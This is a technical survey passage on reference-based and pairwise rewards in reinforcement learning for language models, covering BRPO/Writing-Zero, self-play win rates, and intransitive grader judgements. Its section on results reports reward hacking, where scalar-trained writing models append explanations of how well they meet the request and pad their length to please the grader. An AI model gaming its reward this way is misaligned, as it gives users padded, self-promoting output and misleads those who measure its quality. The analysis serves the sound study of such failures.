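Other developers also compare responses with a prepared reference answer, but they convert the verdict into a reward in different ways. For open-ended questions, *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports a reward of 1 if the response is better than the reference, 0 if it is similar and −1 if it is worse. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), about a model from the e-commerce company Shopee, reports a reward of 1 if the response is at least as good as the reference and 0 if it is worse.

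Treating ties as wins makes the reference saturate sooner. Suppose a policy wins 60% of its comparisons, ties 30% and loses 10%. Under Shopee's rule, 90% of responses get the full reward, and all eight responses in a group get the same reward 43% of the time. Under MiniMax's rule, that happens less than 2% of the time. Shopee's rule also gives the policy little incentive to beat the reference rather than match it, though a clearly better response is less likely to be judged worse by mistake.

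The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) describes a single grader that can handle both reference responses and answer keys. It compares creative writing with a reference answer that serves as a "semantic anchor", and answers to factual questions with the correct answer. It can also use external tools and take response length into account.

Pairwise rewards have another advantage when a run mixes open-ended tasks with ones that a program can check. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) reports that using the probability of a pairwise verdict as the reward made such training more stable. The paper suggests this is because scalar reward models sometimes produce extreme scores, which don't fit well with a verifier's rewards. Since the benefit comes from the probability's bounded scale, it would apply with any reference.

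Nvidia's developers compare responses with each other instead of with prepared references. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), they arrange sixteen responses in a circle and compare each with the next, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for all pairs. Each response is compared with only two others, so its reward depends partly on which neighbours it gets. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a similar method but compares all pairs, to get a better training signal.

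## References drawn at random from the policy's own outputs

A trainer can also do without prepared references and compare each response with one drawn at random, usually from the policy's own responses to the same prompt. The reward then estimates the response's expected win rate, also known as its Borda score:

W(y) = the average of P(y beats a) over references a drawn from a distribution μ

A verdict against one random reference, scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the response's win rate, W(y). If W(y) is 0.6, a single verdict has a standard deviation of 0.49. Averaging verdicts over about 24 independent references reduces this to 0.1, which is the gap in win rate between that response and one that wins half the time.

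### The distribution takes the place of the anchor

The distribution μ is the choice that matters when references are drawn at random. The table shows the expected win rates of three responses under three choices of μ, assuming the Bradley-Terry model.

| Scores of the references | Response at 0 | Response at 2 | Response at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Half at 0, half at 4 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
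| Nine-tenths at 0, one-tenth at 4 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

All three distributions keep the order of the responses, as a single anchor would. A distribution of mostly weak references behaves much like a weak anchor. An even mixture keeps the reward sensitive over a wider range. A response at 6 beats the mixture 20 percentage points more often than a response at 4 does, but it beats references at 2 only 10 points more often.

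When the references come from the policy itself, μ changes with the policy, which can remove the bias toward steady or ambitious styles that a weak or strong anchor creates. Suppose half of a policy's responses are steady, scoring 1, and the other half are ambitious, scoring 3 or −1 with equal chance. Against references drawn from this mixture, both styles win 50% of the time on average. This result depends on the scores being symmetric around their average.

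Several self-play methods use this reward. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) estimates each response's win rate from five samples of the current policy, counting a response's comparison with itself as one half. *S-SPPO* (2026) also takes five samples but averages only over the other responses. The 2024 paper reports that performance on AlpacaEval 2.0 was robust to using two samples instead of five. However, those two were the highest- and lowest-scoring of the five, so the test doesn't show how well a single random reference works.

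Ordinary GRPO does something similar when a group contains only two responses. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the reward term then amounts to a pairwise preference over another sample from the policy, even when the rewards come from a scalar model.

### One draw for the group or one for each response

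A trainer can draw one random reference for the whole group or a separate one for each response. Both give the same expected reward, but separate draws add noise to the comparison within the group. Suppose two responses both score 0, and one is compared with a reference that scores 2 and the other with a reference that scores −2. Their win probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, though they are equally good. In a group of two, GRPO would turn these into advantages of −1 and +1. With a shared reference, both responses would get the same win probability, either 0.12 or 0.88.

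Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, analyses the same choice for random tool failures and grading errors. The algebra carries over to references drawn from outside the group. For two responses of equal quality, the variance of the difference between their rewards is

- 2(v_ref + v_rest) with separate draws
- 2·v_rest with a shared draw

where v_ref is the variance due to the reference and v_rest is all other variance. If references score 2 or −2 with equal chance and the grader returns verdicts, v_ref is 0.145 and v_rest is 0.105. Two responses at 0 then get different verdicts 50% of the time with separate draws and 21% of the time with a shared one.

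A shared draw can reduce noise in the reward differences yet increase noise in the update, because it can remove the signal from a whole group. Sakib gives an example in which a policy succeeds half the time and the grader records 10% of successes as failures. With groups of eight, applying each error to the whole group reduces the variance of the reward differences by 9% but more than doubles the variance of the gradient. When an error affects every success in a group, that group produces no update. A shared reference that is far too strong or too weak has the same effect, while separate draws would spoil only some of the comparisons.

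Sakib also trained a 2-billion-parameter agent with shared and separate tool failures, using three random seeds for each. Sharing raised the final success rate for every seed, by 5.1 percentage points on average, but did not meet the study's preset criterion for faster learning. Sharing grading errors made no clear difference. Across eight checkpoints, sharing reduced gradient variance by 40% to 63% for tool failures and 21% to 30% for grading errors. These results make a shared draw a sensible default, though none of these experiments varied a reference response.

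### Writing-Zero's random group member

Jia and colleagues introduced Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO) in June 2025. It picks one of the G sampled responses at random as the reference for the whole group. A response that beats the reference gets +1 and any other gets −1, and these rewards serve as advantages without GRPO's normalisation.

Suppose the grader can put the G responses in a strict order, and consider a response that beats k of the other G − 1. If one of those others is the reference, the response wins with chance k/(G − 1), so its expected reward is

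k/(G − 1) − (1 − k/(G − 1)) = 2k/(G − 1) − 1

The expected reward is therefore linear in rank. In a group of eight, it rises from −1 for the worst response to +1 for the best, in steps of 2/7. A round robin gives the same values once its win shares are rescaled from −1 to +1, but it needs many more comparisons.

A single update, though, uses only two reward values. If the reference is the third-worst of eight responses, the five above it get +1 and the two below it get −1. Since the policy rarely writes the same response twice, a finer ranking emerges only as the weights average over similar responses in many groups.

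### Does the average advantage equal zero?

Jia and colleagues justify leaving out normalisation by claiming that the expected advantage is zero, which is true if the trainer excludes the reference and there are no ties. For any two responses A and B, A's reward when B is the reference is the negative of B's reward when A is the reference. Both cases are equally likely, so they cancel in expectation. But the average reward for any one choice of reference can differ from zero. In the group of eight above, the seven rewards average +0.43.

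If the reference also counts as a loss, the expected mean is −1/G, or −0.125 for a group of eight. The formulas in *Open Rubric System* suggest that it does, because they compare the reference with every response in the group, including itself, and give −1 to any response that doesn't score strictly higher. But Jia and colleagues also describe the algorithm as comparing "every other response" with the reference, which would leave the reference out.

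The extra −1 has little effect on the direction of training, because it falls on a randomly chosen response and so doesn't favour any kind of response on average. It does add noise, because in one group in eight it falls on the best response, which training then pushes down at full strength. Counting the self-comparison as a tie worth 0 would avoid this.

Ties have a larger effect, because BRPO treats them as losses. Suppose again that half of a policy's responses are steady and half are ambitious, and that the grader always picks the higher-scoring response and calls equal scores a tie. If ties are worth 0, both styles have an average reward of 0. If ties are worth −1, the steady style averages −0.50 and the ambitious style −0.25, because steady responses tie with each other more often than ambitious ones do. Training therefore favours the ambitious style, although neither is better on average.

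Repeated voting in effect makes ties more common, because a response must win every vote to get +1 and a split vote earns −1. A response exactly as good as the reference wins both of two independent votes only a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −0.5. Jia and colleagues leave open whether a split vote should earn 0 instead.

Subtracting the group mean would correct for a reference that happens to be weak or strong, but it isn't obvious that this is safe when the reference belongs to the group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show that when rewards depend on the rest of the group, subtracting the mean changes what training maximises. Without the division by the standard deviation, the expected update favours responses according to

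own reward − (effect on the other responses' total reward)/(G − 1)

This is harmless for win rates without ties. Wins within a group add up to a constant, so one response can gain only what the others lose. The two terms then point in the same direction, and the update is G/(G − 1) times as large, or 14% larger for a group of eight. When ties count as losses, subtracting the mean also reduces the weight of the tie penalty relative to wins and losses, by a quarter for a group of eight. BRPO leaves out this step and so seems to lose a useful correction.

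### The filter for lopsided groups

When a reference is badly matched, BRPO drops the prompt from the batch rather than correcting for the mismatch. It does this if the absolute value of the average reward exceeds 0.6, which in a group of sixteen means the rewards sum to at least 10 or at most -10.

This filter removes more data when the grader is more consistent. If the grader puts sixteen responses in a strict order and the reference counts as a loss, the filter drops the group for seven of the sixteen possible references (the three weakest and the four strongest), or 44% of groups. If the grader guessed at random, the filter would drop about 2%.

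The filter also changes the linear relation between rank and reward. In the groups that remain, the best four responses always win and the worst four always get −1, so all responses in the top quarter have the same expected reward, as do all those in the bottom quarter. In this example, the filter happens to restore the mean to zero because it removes one more strong reference than weak references.

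### Results against a scalar reward

Jia and colleagues trained two models with BRPO. Writing-Zero started from Qwen3-32B-Base without fine-tuning, and Writing-R1 started from an in-house model fine-tuned to reason before writing. For comparison, they trained each starting model using GRPO with a scalar reward model.

| Model | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | 6.89 | 1.23 |
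| With scalar rewards and GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| With pairwise rewards and BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Writing-Zero with two votes | 8.35 | 3.86 |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| With scalar rewards and GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| With pairwise rewards and BRPO (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The two tests give conflicting results on which reward is better. On WritingBench, the scalar reward did better from both starting points, but its score for the base model is not credible, because that model's responses had degenerated into largely unreadable text and still received the highest score in the table. The in-house test uses 211 user queries and a separate reward model that the developers trained on human preferences. They report that this model's scores agree closely with human judgements.

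People also compared Writing-R1 with the other models on 166 prompts. It clearly improved on the fine-tuned model it started from, winning 47 comparisons and losing 13. Against the model trained with scalar rewards, it won 28 and lost 18, with 120 ties. If these two models were equally good, wins and losses would split at least this unevenly about 18% of the time.

The evidence on reward hacking is stronger. Models trained on writing often learn to append an explanation of how well their text meets the request. These explanations made up 22% of the average response from the base model trained with scalar rewards, compared with 4% for Writing-Zero and 10% for the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. Writing-Zero's responses were also 31% shorter than those of the scalar-trained model. The models that started from the fine-tuned one still added some explanations. In a published example,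 a user asks for a farewell card for a cat. The scalar-trained model writes four versions and an explanation, while Writing-R1 writes one card and five points about its design.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the random reference. Switching from the scalar baseline to BRPO introduces a reference, but it also changes the grader, the form of the reward, the normalisation and the filter. The only comparison within BRPO is between one vote and two, and the difference is tiny. A direct test would keep the pairwise grader and reward but replace the random group member with a fixed response to each prompt.

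### When the reference improves with the policy

Jia and colleagues first considered using the best response from an earlier group as the reference. They decided against it because the policy would soon surpass that response, and because finding the best response would take a consistent ranking, which they thought would require an additional scalar reward model. A random response from the current group doesn't have to be stored or ranked, and its quality rises as the policy improves.

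Drawing the reference at random from the policy's own outputs prevents the reward saturation that occurs when the policy improves well past a fixed reference. A single draw can still be an outlier, which is why BRPO needs its filter.

A reward with a moving reference can't measure progress, so Jia and colleagues had to use the separate reward model from their in-house test to see whether Writing-Zero was improving. Such a reward can still guide training because each update treats the references as fixed. In Gao and colleagues' analysis, if training counted a response's full effect on the rewards of its groupmates, that effect would exactly cancel the response's own gain, leaving no gradient. *REBEL* (2024) describes the same idea, which it credits to Swamy and colleagues (2024), as a reward function that changes at every iteration.

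A policy's own samples can also become so close in quality that a grader can't reliably pick the better one. If the scores of a policy's responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, the better of two random responses wins only about 63% of the time, even with an unbiased grader. This falls towards 50% if training makes the responses more alike. A fixed reference doesn't solve the problem, since the responses are just as close to each other, but a random reference adds noise because the reward also depends on which sample is drawn.

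Drawing the reference from the current policy also removes a limit on reward hacking. Suppose 100 extra words raise a response's score from the grader as much as half a point of quality does. If a policy's responses are 600 words longer than a fixed reference of equal quality, another 100 words raise the win probability from 0.95 to 0.97. Against a reference from the current policy, which is as long as the typical response, the same 100 words raise it from 0.50 to 0.62. The incentive to add words stays this strong however long the responses become. Writing-Zero's resistance to padding therefore probably comes more from its grader than from its choice of reference.

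## Intransitive judgements by language-model graders

A grader's judgements are intransitive when they can't be explained by giving each response a single score. In a hard cycle, the grader prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that a reward function, which assigns one number to each response, can represent a preference that is transitive and covers every pair. It can't represent a cycle, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

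A soft violation involves no such contradiction. The grader prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, but the strengths of the three preferences don't fit together. If L(A, B) stands for the log-odds that A beats B, the Bradley-Terry model requires

L(A, B) + L(B, C) = L(A, C)

because the score of B cancels. The converse is also true. If the equation holds for every three responses, a score of 0 for one response, and for each other response its log-odds against that one, reproduces every win probability. Checking all triples is therefore a complete test of the model, as long as no probability is exactly 0 or 1. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the same condition as a training loss, which penalises a model when the first two log-odds don't add up to the third.

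*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4-Turbo graded responses from several models, including its own. It preferred its own responses to GPT-4o's 50% of the time, and GPT-4o's to Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. The log-odds of these rates, 0 and 0.75, add up to 0.75, so it should also prefer its own responses to Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. It preferred them 72% of the time, which is 0.94 in log-odds, about 0.19 higher than the sum.

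Chance could produce a gap of this size. If each of the 805 prompts gave an independent win or loss, the gap would have a standard error of about 0.13. Averages over prompts can also violate the equation even if the grader satisfies it on every prompt, because the sigmoid is nonlinear.

A grader that has one score for each response can still fail the log-odds test if its win probabilities follow a curve other than the sigmoid. Under Thurstone's model, a score gap of 1 gives a win probability of 84% and a gap of 2 gives 97.7%. The log-odds are 1.67 and 3.76, but the test requires the second to be twice the first, or 3.34. A weaker test, strong stochastic transitivity, doesn't assume a particular curve. It requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the higher of those two rates.

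For hard cycles, the usual measure is the share of triples that are circular. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula from Kendall and Smith that needs only the number of wins w of each of n responses:

circular triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2

If four responses win 2, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons with each other, two of the four triples are circular. In large sets, at most about a quarter of triples can be circular. A grader that picks every winner at random also averages about a quarter, so a cycle rate of 20% is close to what random guessing would produce.

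### Where intransitivity comes from

Random error produces cycles even if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. If the grader gives one independent verdict per pair, three equally good responses form a cycle 25% of the time. The rate falls to 13% when adjacent scores are 1 point apart, and to under 0.5% when they are 3 points apart. For three samples from a policy whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the rate is about 21%.

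Position bias can create a cycle without any randomness. Suppose A, B and C are so close in quality that a grader always picks whichever response it sees first. If it sees A before B, B before C and C before A, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Judging each pair in both orders turns all three verdicts into ties. *Reliability without Validity* reports that swapping the order changes the verdict on MT-Bench 3.5% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 11.4% for GPT-5.4 and 18.9% for the much smaller Qwen 3 8B.

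Averaging win probabilities over both orders can leave a soft violation. Suppose the favoured position adds 2 points to a response's log-odds of winning. A response that is 1 point better than another then wins 61% of the time on average, and one that is 2 points better wins 74%. The log-odds condition predicts 71% for the 2-point gap, because it adds the log-odds of two 61% steps. Averaging the log-odds instead avoids this error.

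A grader that follows a fixed rule can also produce cycles if the rule uses different criteria for different pairs. For example, it might prefer the more accurate response when two responses differ by at least 2 points on accuracy, and the one with better style otherwise.

| Response | Accuracy | Style |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 |

A grader's preferences form a cycle if it prefers response A to B and B to C for style, but C to A for accuracy. Cycles can also arise when models are compared by a vote across several metrics. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) searched benchmark results for such cycles, using six metrics including accuracy, running time and output length, and concluded that they are widespread when accuracy and efficiency are considered together. Its search finds cycles easily because it counts a benchmark subject as cyclic if any of the 20 possible sets of three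 metrics produces a cycle.

The remaining cause is averaging over people. Suppose three people each have a consistent ranking:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose there are three rankings of responses A, B and C. Two place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A. A grader that reproduces their average prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3. The log-odds of A over B and of B over C are both 0.69, so A should beat C with log-odds of 1.39, but the actual figure is −0.69. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace this paradox to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. Condorcet later formalised it, and Kenneth May extended it to probabilities in 1954.

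In this example, the choice of reference response determines whose ranking the rewards follow. Against B, A wins 67% of the time, a copy of B wins 50% and C wins 33%, so the rewards follow person 1's ranking. They follow person 2's ranking when C is the reference and person 3's when A is. Changing the strength of the grader's preferences or the scale of the rewards would not remove this dependence.

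A scalar reward model fitted to these three people's choices would give A, B and C equal scores and fail to represent the cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes an alternative, the General Preference Model, which represents each response by a vector. It computes a preference score from two vectors, and swapping the vectors reverses the score's sign. In two dimensions, three vectors of equal length pointing 120 degrees apart would each beat the next.

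### Twenty models on AlpacaEval

Xu and colleagues took the responses of 20 models to AlpacaEval's prompts and had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now old, compare them. For each pair, they averaged the grader's win probabilities over both orders, calling the grader twice per order. They then examined four triples of models in detail, chosen by how far apart the models were on the AlpacaEval leaderboard.

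The table gives the share of prompts with non-transitive judgements. In the columns marked "near-ties", a win probability between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie.

| Models in the triple | GPT-4-Turbo, near-ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no threshold | GPT-3.5-Turbo, near-ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Lower two similar | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
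| Upper two similar | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All similar | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Most of the patterns counted in the headline rates, 4% to 8% for GPT-4-Turbo and 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, therefore involve near-ties. A perfect Bradley-Terry grader could produce some of these patterns. For example, if A, C and B have scores of 0.12, 0.06 and 0, A beats B with probability 0.53, which counts as a win, while the other two comparisons count as ties. The paper classes this pattern as non-transitive. Without the threshold, the rates are at most 3% for both graders.

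For GPT-4-Turbo, non-transitive judgements were most common among models of similar quality, by both measures, but GPT-3.5-Turbo didn't show this pattern. Swapping the order of the responses changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences on more than 96% of prompts, so averaging over both orders left many near-ties. Xu and colleagues suggest that its remaining preferences come from other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses, which would produce few cycles because they rank responses consistently.

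They also measure soft violations by predicting each win probability from the other two and calculating how far the observed probability is from the prediction. (Their printed formula for the prediction has a sign reversed.) The average mismatch was 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. As written, the measure calculates the mismatch before averaging over calls, so a strong position bias is enough to raise it.

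Position bias accounts for nearly all the non-transitive judgements among the similar models. On 217 of the 805 prompts, GPT-4-Turbo kept all three preferences when the order of the responses changed. Its preferences were non-transitive on only one of those prompts, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause, because some non-transitive judgements remain on prompts where order made no difference, but for this triple and the standard prompt there is only one such case.

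Judging in both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive judgements by 17% to 44%, compared with choosing the order at random. For GPT-3.5-Turbo it slightly increased them, since its conflicting verdicts became ties. The researchers also tried other grading prompts on the similar models:

| Prompt for GPT-4-Turbo | Non-transitive prompts, near-ties | Non-transitive prompts, no threshold |
|---|---|---|
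| Direct choice | 68 | 23 |
| Direct choice with checklist | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning first | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning and checklist | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning, ties allowed | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning, checklist, ties allowed | 193 | 139 |

Reasoning made individual preferences more stable when the order of the responses changed, but it more than doubled the number of non-transitive prompts. This may be because reasoning pushes a grader's probabilities close to 0 or 1. If the two orders then give opposite verdicts, the probabilities average almost exactly 0.5, which is a tie, whereas two moderate probabilities rarely average to 0.5. Allowing ties raised the number of non-transitive prompts without the near-tie threshold, but the number fell slightly with the threshold and no checklist.

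When the researchers averaged over all prompts, no hard cycle remained among the 1,140 triples formed by the 20 models, and the mean soft mismatch was only 0.0004. With a single call per comparison and a random order, the mean soft mismatch rose to 0.0005 and at least one cycle appeared, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

### Changed ranks are weak evidence of cycles

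The same study ranked the models 20 times, using each as the baseline in turn. Only four of the 20 models kept the same rank throughout. On average, 61% of the models held the same position in any two rankings. Xu and colleagues attribute the changes in rank to intransitivity.

Changed ranks alone don't prove that the grader is intransitive. Saturation can also change ranks, and so can a difference in consistency between two models, even if the Bradley-Terry model holds on every prompt. Sampling noise can change them too. Qwen1.5-72B and Claude 3 Sonnet had leaderboard win rates of 26.5% and 25.6%, each with a standard error of about 1.5 points. Exact rank is also a strict measure, since one model falling from fifth to tenth changes the ranks of six models. Separating these causes would require checking the log-odds condition prompt by prompt, or simulating how much the ranks would move under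 a fitted Bradley-Terry model.

Xu and colleagues instead compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. The resulting ranking agreed better with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena than the ranking from AlpacaEval's single baseline did. With a correction for response length, Spearman's rank correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4% and Kendall's from 82.1% to 86.3%. The number of model pairs in the wrong order, out of 190, fell from 17 to 13 with the correction and from 35 to 30 without it.

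The length correction therefore helped far more than the round robin, cutting the errors of the single-baseline ranking from 35 to 17. The round robin compares each model with 19 opponents instead of one. Some of its advantage may come from this extra data, so its gain doesn't show how much intransitivity had harmed the ranking.

### Newer graders

Strict cycles are also rare in measurements with newer graders. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested GPT-5.4 nano and mini, two Ministral 3 models and two Gemma 3 models on 200 school reading texts and 200 student essays. Each grader judged each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as ties. None of the six graders produced a strict cycle on either set.

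The remaining intransitivity involved ties. In the most common pattern, A tied with B and B tied with C, but there was a clear preference between A and C. This pattern made up 4% to 14% of triples for five of the graders and 27% to 29% for the smallest Gemma. Brocai and Becker note that it can be valid, since two differences too small to detect may add up to one large enough to detect. In the rarer pattern, which never exceeded 5% of triples, A beat B and B beat C, but A tied with C.

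A grader that makes many intransitive judgements can still rank texts well. The smallest Gemma changed its verdict on most pairs when the order of the texts changed, yet its rankings correlated with human ones at 0.68 and 0.67, about the same as GPT-5.4 nano's 0.69 and 0.68. Across all graders, consistency on pairs that people rated far apart predicted ranking quality much better than overall intransitivity did. This is less reassuring for training, where one policy writes all the responses and few pairs are far apart.

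In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found cycles more often on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for graders. They had models compare every pair in sets of four answers. At least one cycle appeared in 5.0% of sets for GPT-5.2 and up to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with the 62.5% that coin flips would produce. The models' rates correspond to roughly 1% to 4% of triples, since a set with a cycle usually contains one or two circular triples out of four.

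A grading prompt can also lower the cycle rate by producing more ties, which leave fewer verdicts that could form a cycle. Liu and colleagues tried four grading prompts with Qwen3-32B. Three gave cycles in 5.7% to 6.7% of sets and accuracy of 82% to 86%. The fourth gave cycles in only 2.3% of sets, but its accuracy was 77%. Ties may also help to explain why Brocai and Becker found no strict cycles.

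*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports higher rates of intransitivity for long answers to questions: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. It appears to leave out triples in which one answer beat both others in the first two comparisons. These triples are always transitive, so leaving them out would make the rates higher than if they were calculated over all triples.

Stronger models seem to make fewer circular choices in general. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose which of two tasks to perform and found that cycles were less common in more capable models. But choosing a task is different from grading a response, and stronger graders don't always do better in the comparisons above.

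None of these studies measured cycles among several samples from one policy, and there seems to be no published 2026 measurement for current graders. Liu and colleagues compared such samples in pairs during training, but they measured the cycle rates above on RewardBench 2. Rates in training could be considerably higher, because the responses are closer in quality. In the run by Jia and colleagues, the grader often gave conflicting verdicts on a pair from the policy when the order was swapped. If a trainer records these conflicts as ties, most of the intransitivity will involve ties, but if it uses one verdict from a random order, there will be many more cycles.

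### Error or real structure

Liu and colleagues interpret cycles as random error. Their model assumes that the responses have one true ranking and that each verdict independently matches it with the same probability. Because the model assumes that cycles are errors, it can't test whether they are. Better evidence for this interpretation is that non-transitive judgements are concentrated in close pairs and in pairs where order matters, and that almost none remain after averaging over prompts.

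Chawla and colleagues propose the opposite reading, that a language model mixes several consistent rankings, much as the three people do. They had seven open-weight models repeatedly choose between 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. In nearly every case, violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than sampling noise around a single ranking would produce. This was true even when the wording and display order were fixed.

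In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. To explain such patterns, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores and rate of random guessing. On pairs left out of the fit, the mixture predicted choices better than a single Bradley-Terry model for the half-life and moral tasks, but had little or no advantage for jokes and cities.

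This is good evidence that the violations aren't purely random, but weaker evidence for several coherent sets of values. The researchers report significant violations even in the eight of 28 combinations of model and task where the fitted mixture collapsed to a single ranking, so something other than a mixture must explain those. They also acknowledge that they can't distinguish a mixture from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

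Unequal noise is another possibility, because their test assumes the same noise for every item. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0 in Thurstone's model, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 for A and B and 2 for C. A beats B 92% of the time but beats C only 83% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, although the scores give a single ranking and A is favoured against both B and C. Bower and Balzano's data on legislative districts show the same pattern.

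Some of the structure is error. On the city task, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 41st out of 50 in its main fitted ranking but third in two others, which together had 41% of the weight. Nearly 14% of triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% overall. Cities have one true order by population, so these rankings reflect confused knowledge rather than different values. An equally persistent error would be harder to recognise on a writing task.

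In principle, a grader can repeat the same cycle in every run, or produce a ranking without cycles that changes each time. Pokharel and colleagues had Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models set priorities for housing and emergency care. The Llama model's verdicts contained the fewest circular triples, but the Qwen model's rankings agreed best from one run to the next.

Counting cycles separately by direction would help to distinguish random error from stable structure. Under the Bradley-Terry model with independent verdicts, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is exactly as likely as its reverse. More generally, the logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies equals L(A, B) + L(B, C) − L(A, C), the gap in the log-odds condition. If a randomly chosen one of the three people judges each comparison, the first cycle occurs 30% of the time and its reverse 4%, a ratio of 8 to 1 that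 can't be seen in a total count of cycles.

The remedy that can work in a training run depends on whether intransitive judgements come from random error or a stable cycle. More votes on the same pair reduce random error but strengthen a stable cycle. If the majority of nine independent votes drawn from the three people's verdicts decides each comparison, each response beats the next 86% of the time instead of 67%. The choice of reference then has a larger effect on which response training reinforces.

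## What training aims at when preferences are cyclic

On average, the three people with conflicting rankings prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3, which makes a stable cycle. A single grader with a persistent quirk could have the same preferences, and a policy that can write only these three responses would then get the same rewards.

### Training against one reference

If the reward is the win probability against a single reference, each reference favours a different response:

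| Reference | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | C |
| B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | A |
| C | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | B |

A fixed reference response at least gives training a stable target. If the reference policy produces all three responses equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy with A as the reference response produces C 82% of the time. The average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.63 as training approaches that policy. It could rise in the same way if C were the best response, so the training curve doesn't show whether preferences are cyclic.

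Now suppose the developer keeps replacing the reference with whatever response the policy has learned to favour. Starting from A, the policy learns to write C, then B, then A again. Each new policy beats the one before it 67% of the time, but loses 67% of the time to the one from two replacements earlier. A developer who made only the first comparison would see what looks like steady progress.

References drawn from the current policy make the target rotate more gradually. If the policy writes A, B and C with shares a, b and c, their expected win rates are

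W(A) = 1/2 + (b − c)/6
W(B) = 1/2 + (c − a)/6
W(C) = 1/2 + (a − b)/6

Each response does well when the one it beats is common and badly when the one that beats it is common. If A becomes common, C gains. C's rise then helps B, and B's rise helps A.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* says that SPPO, the 2024 self-play method that estimates win rates from five samples, is based on an update that multiplies each response's share by exp(η·W) and rescales the shares to add up to 1. With a step size η of 1, a policy that starts near equal shares circles around them about once every 65 updates, and each circle is about a third wider than the last. The policy's average reward stays at exactly 0.5.

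### What the reference pool contains

The same formulas apply to a fixed pool of references, with a, b and c as the shares of the pool.

| Pool | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third of each | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Half A, a quarter B, a quarter C | 0.500 | 0.458 | 0.542 |

With equal shares, all three responses tie, so training doesn't favor any of them. With the second pool, C wins because it beats A, which is over-represented. A developer who fills the pool with samples from the starting policy therefore rewards whatever beats that policy's most common response.

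Small pools are often this lopsided by chance. If a developer draws eight references from a policy that writes A, B and C equally often, each response's expected win rate varies between pools with a standard deviation of about 0.05, which is larger than C's advantage of 0.042 in the table. Keeping the same eight references for the whole run also keeps the accidental preference on that prompt.

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, also has a fixed comparison distribution. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, write its objective as the average of

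P(y beats y′) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y′ drawn from a fixed policy μ

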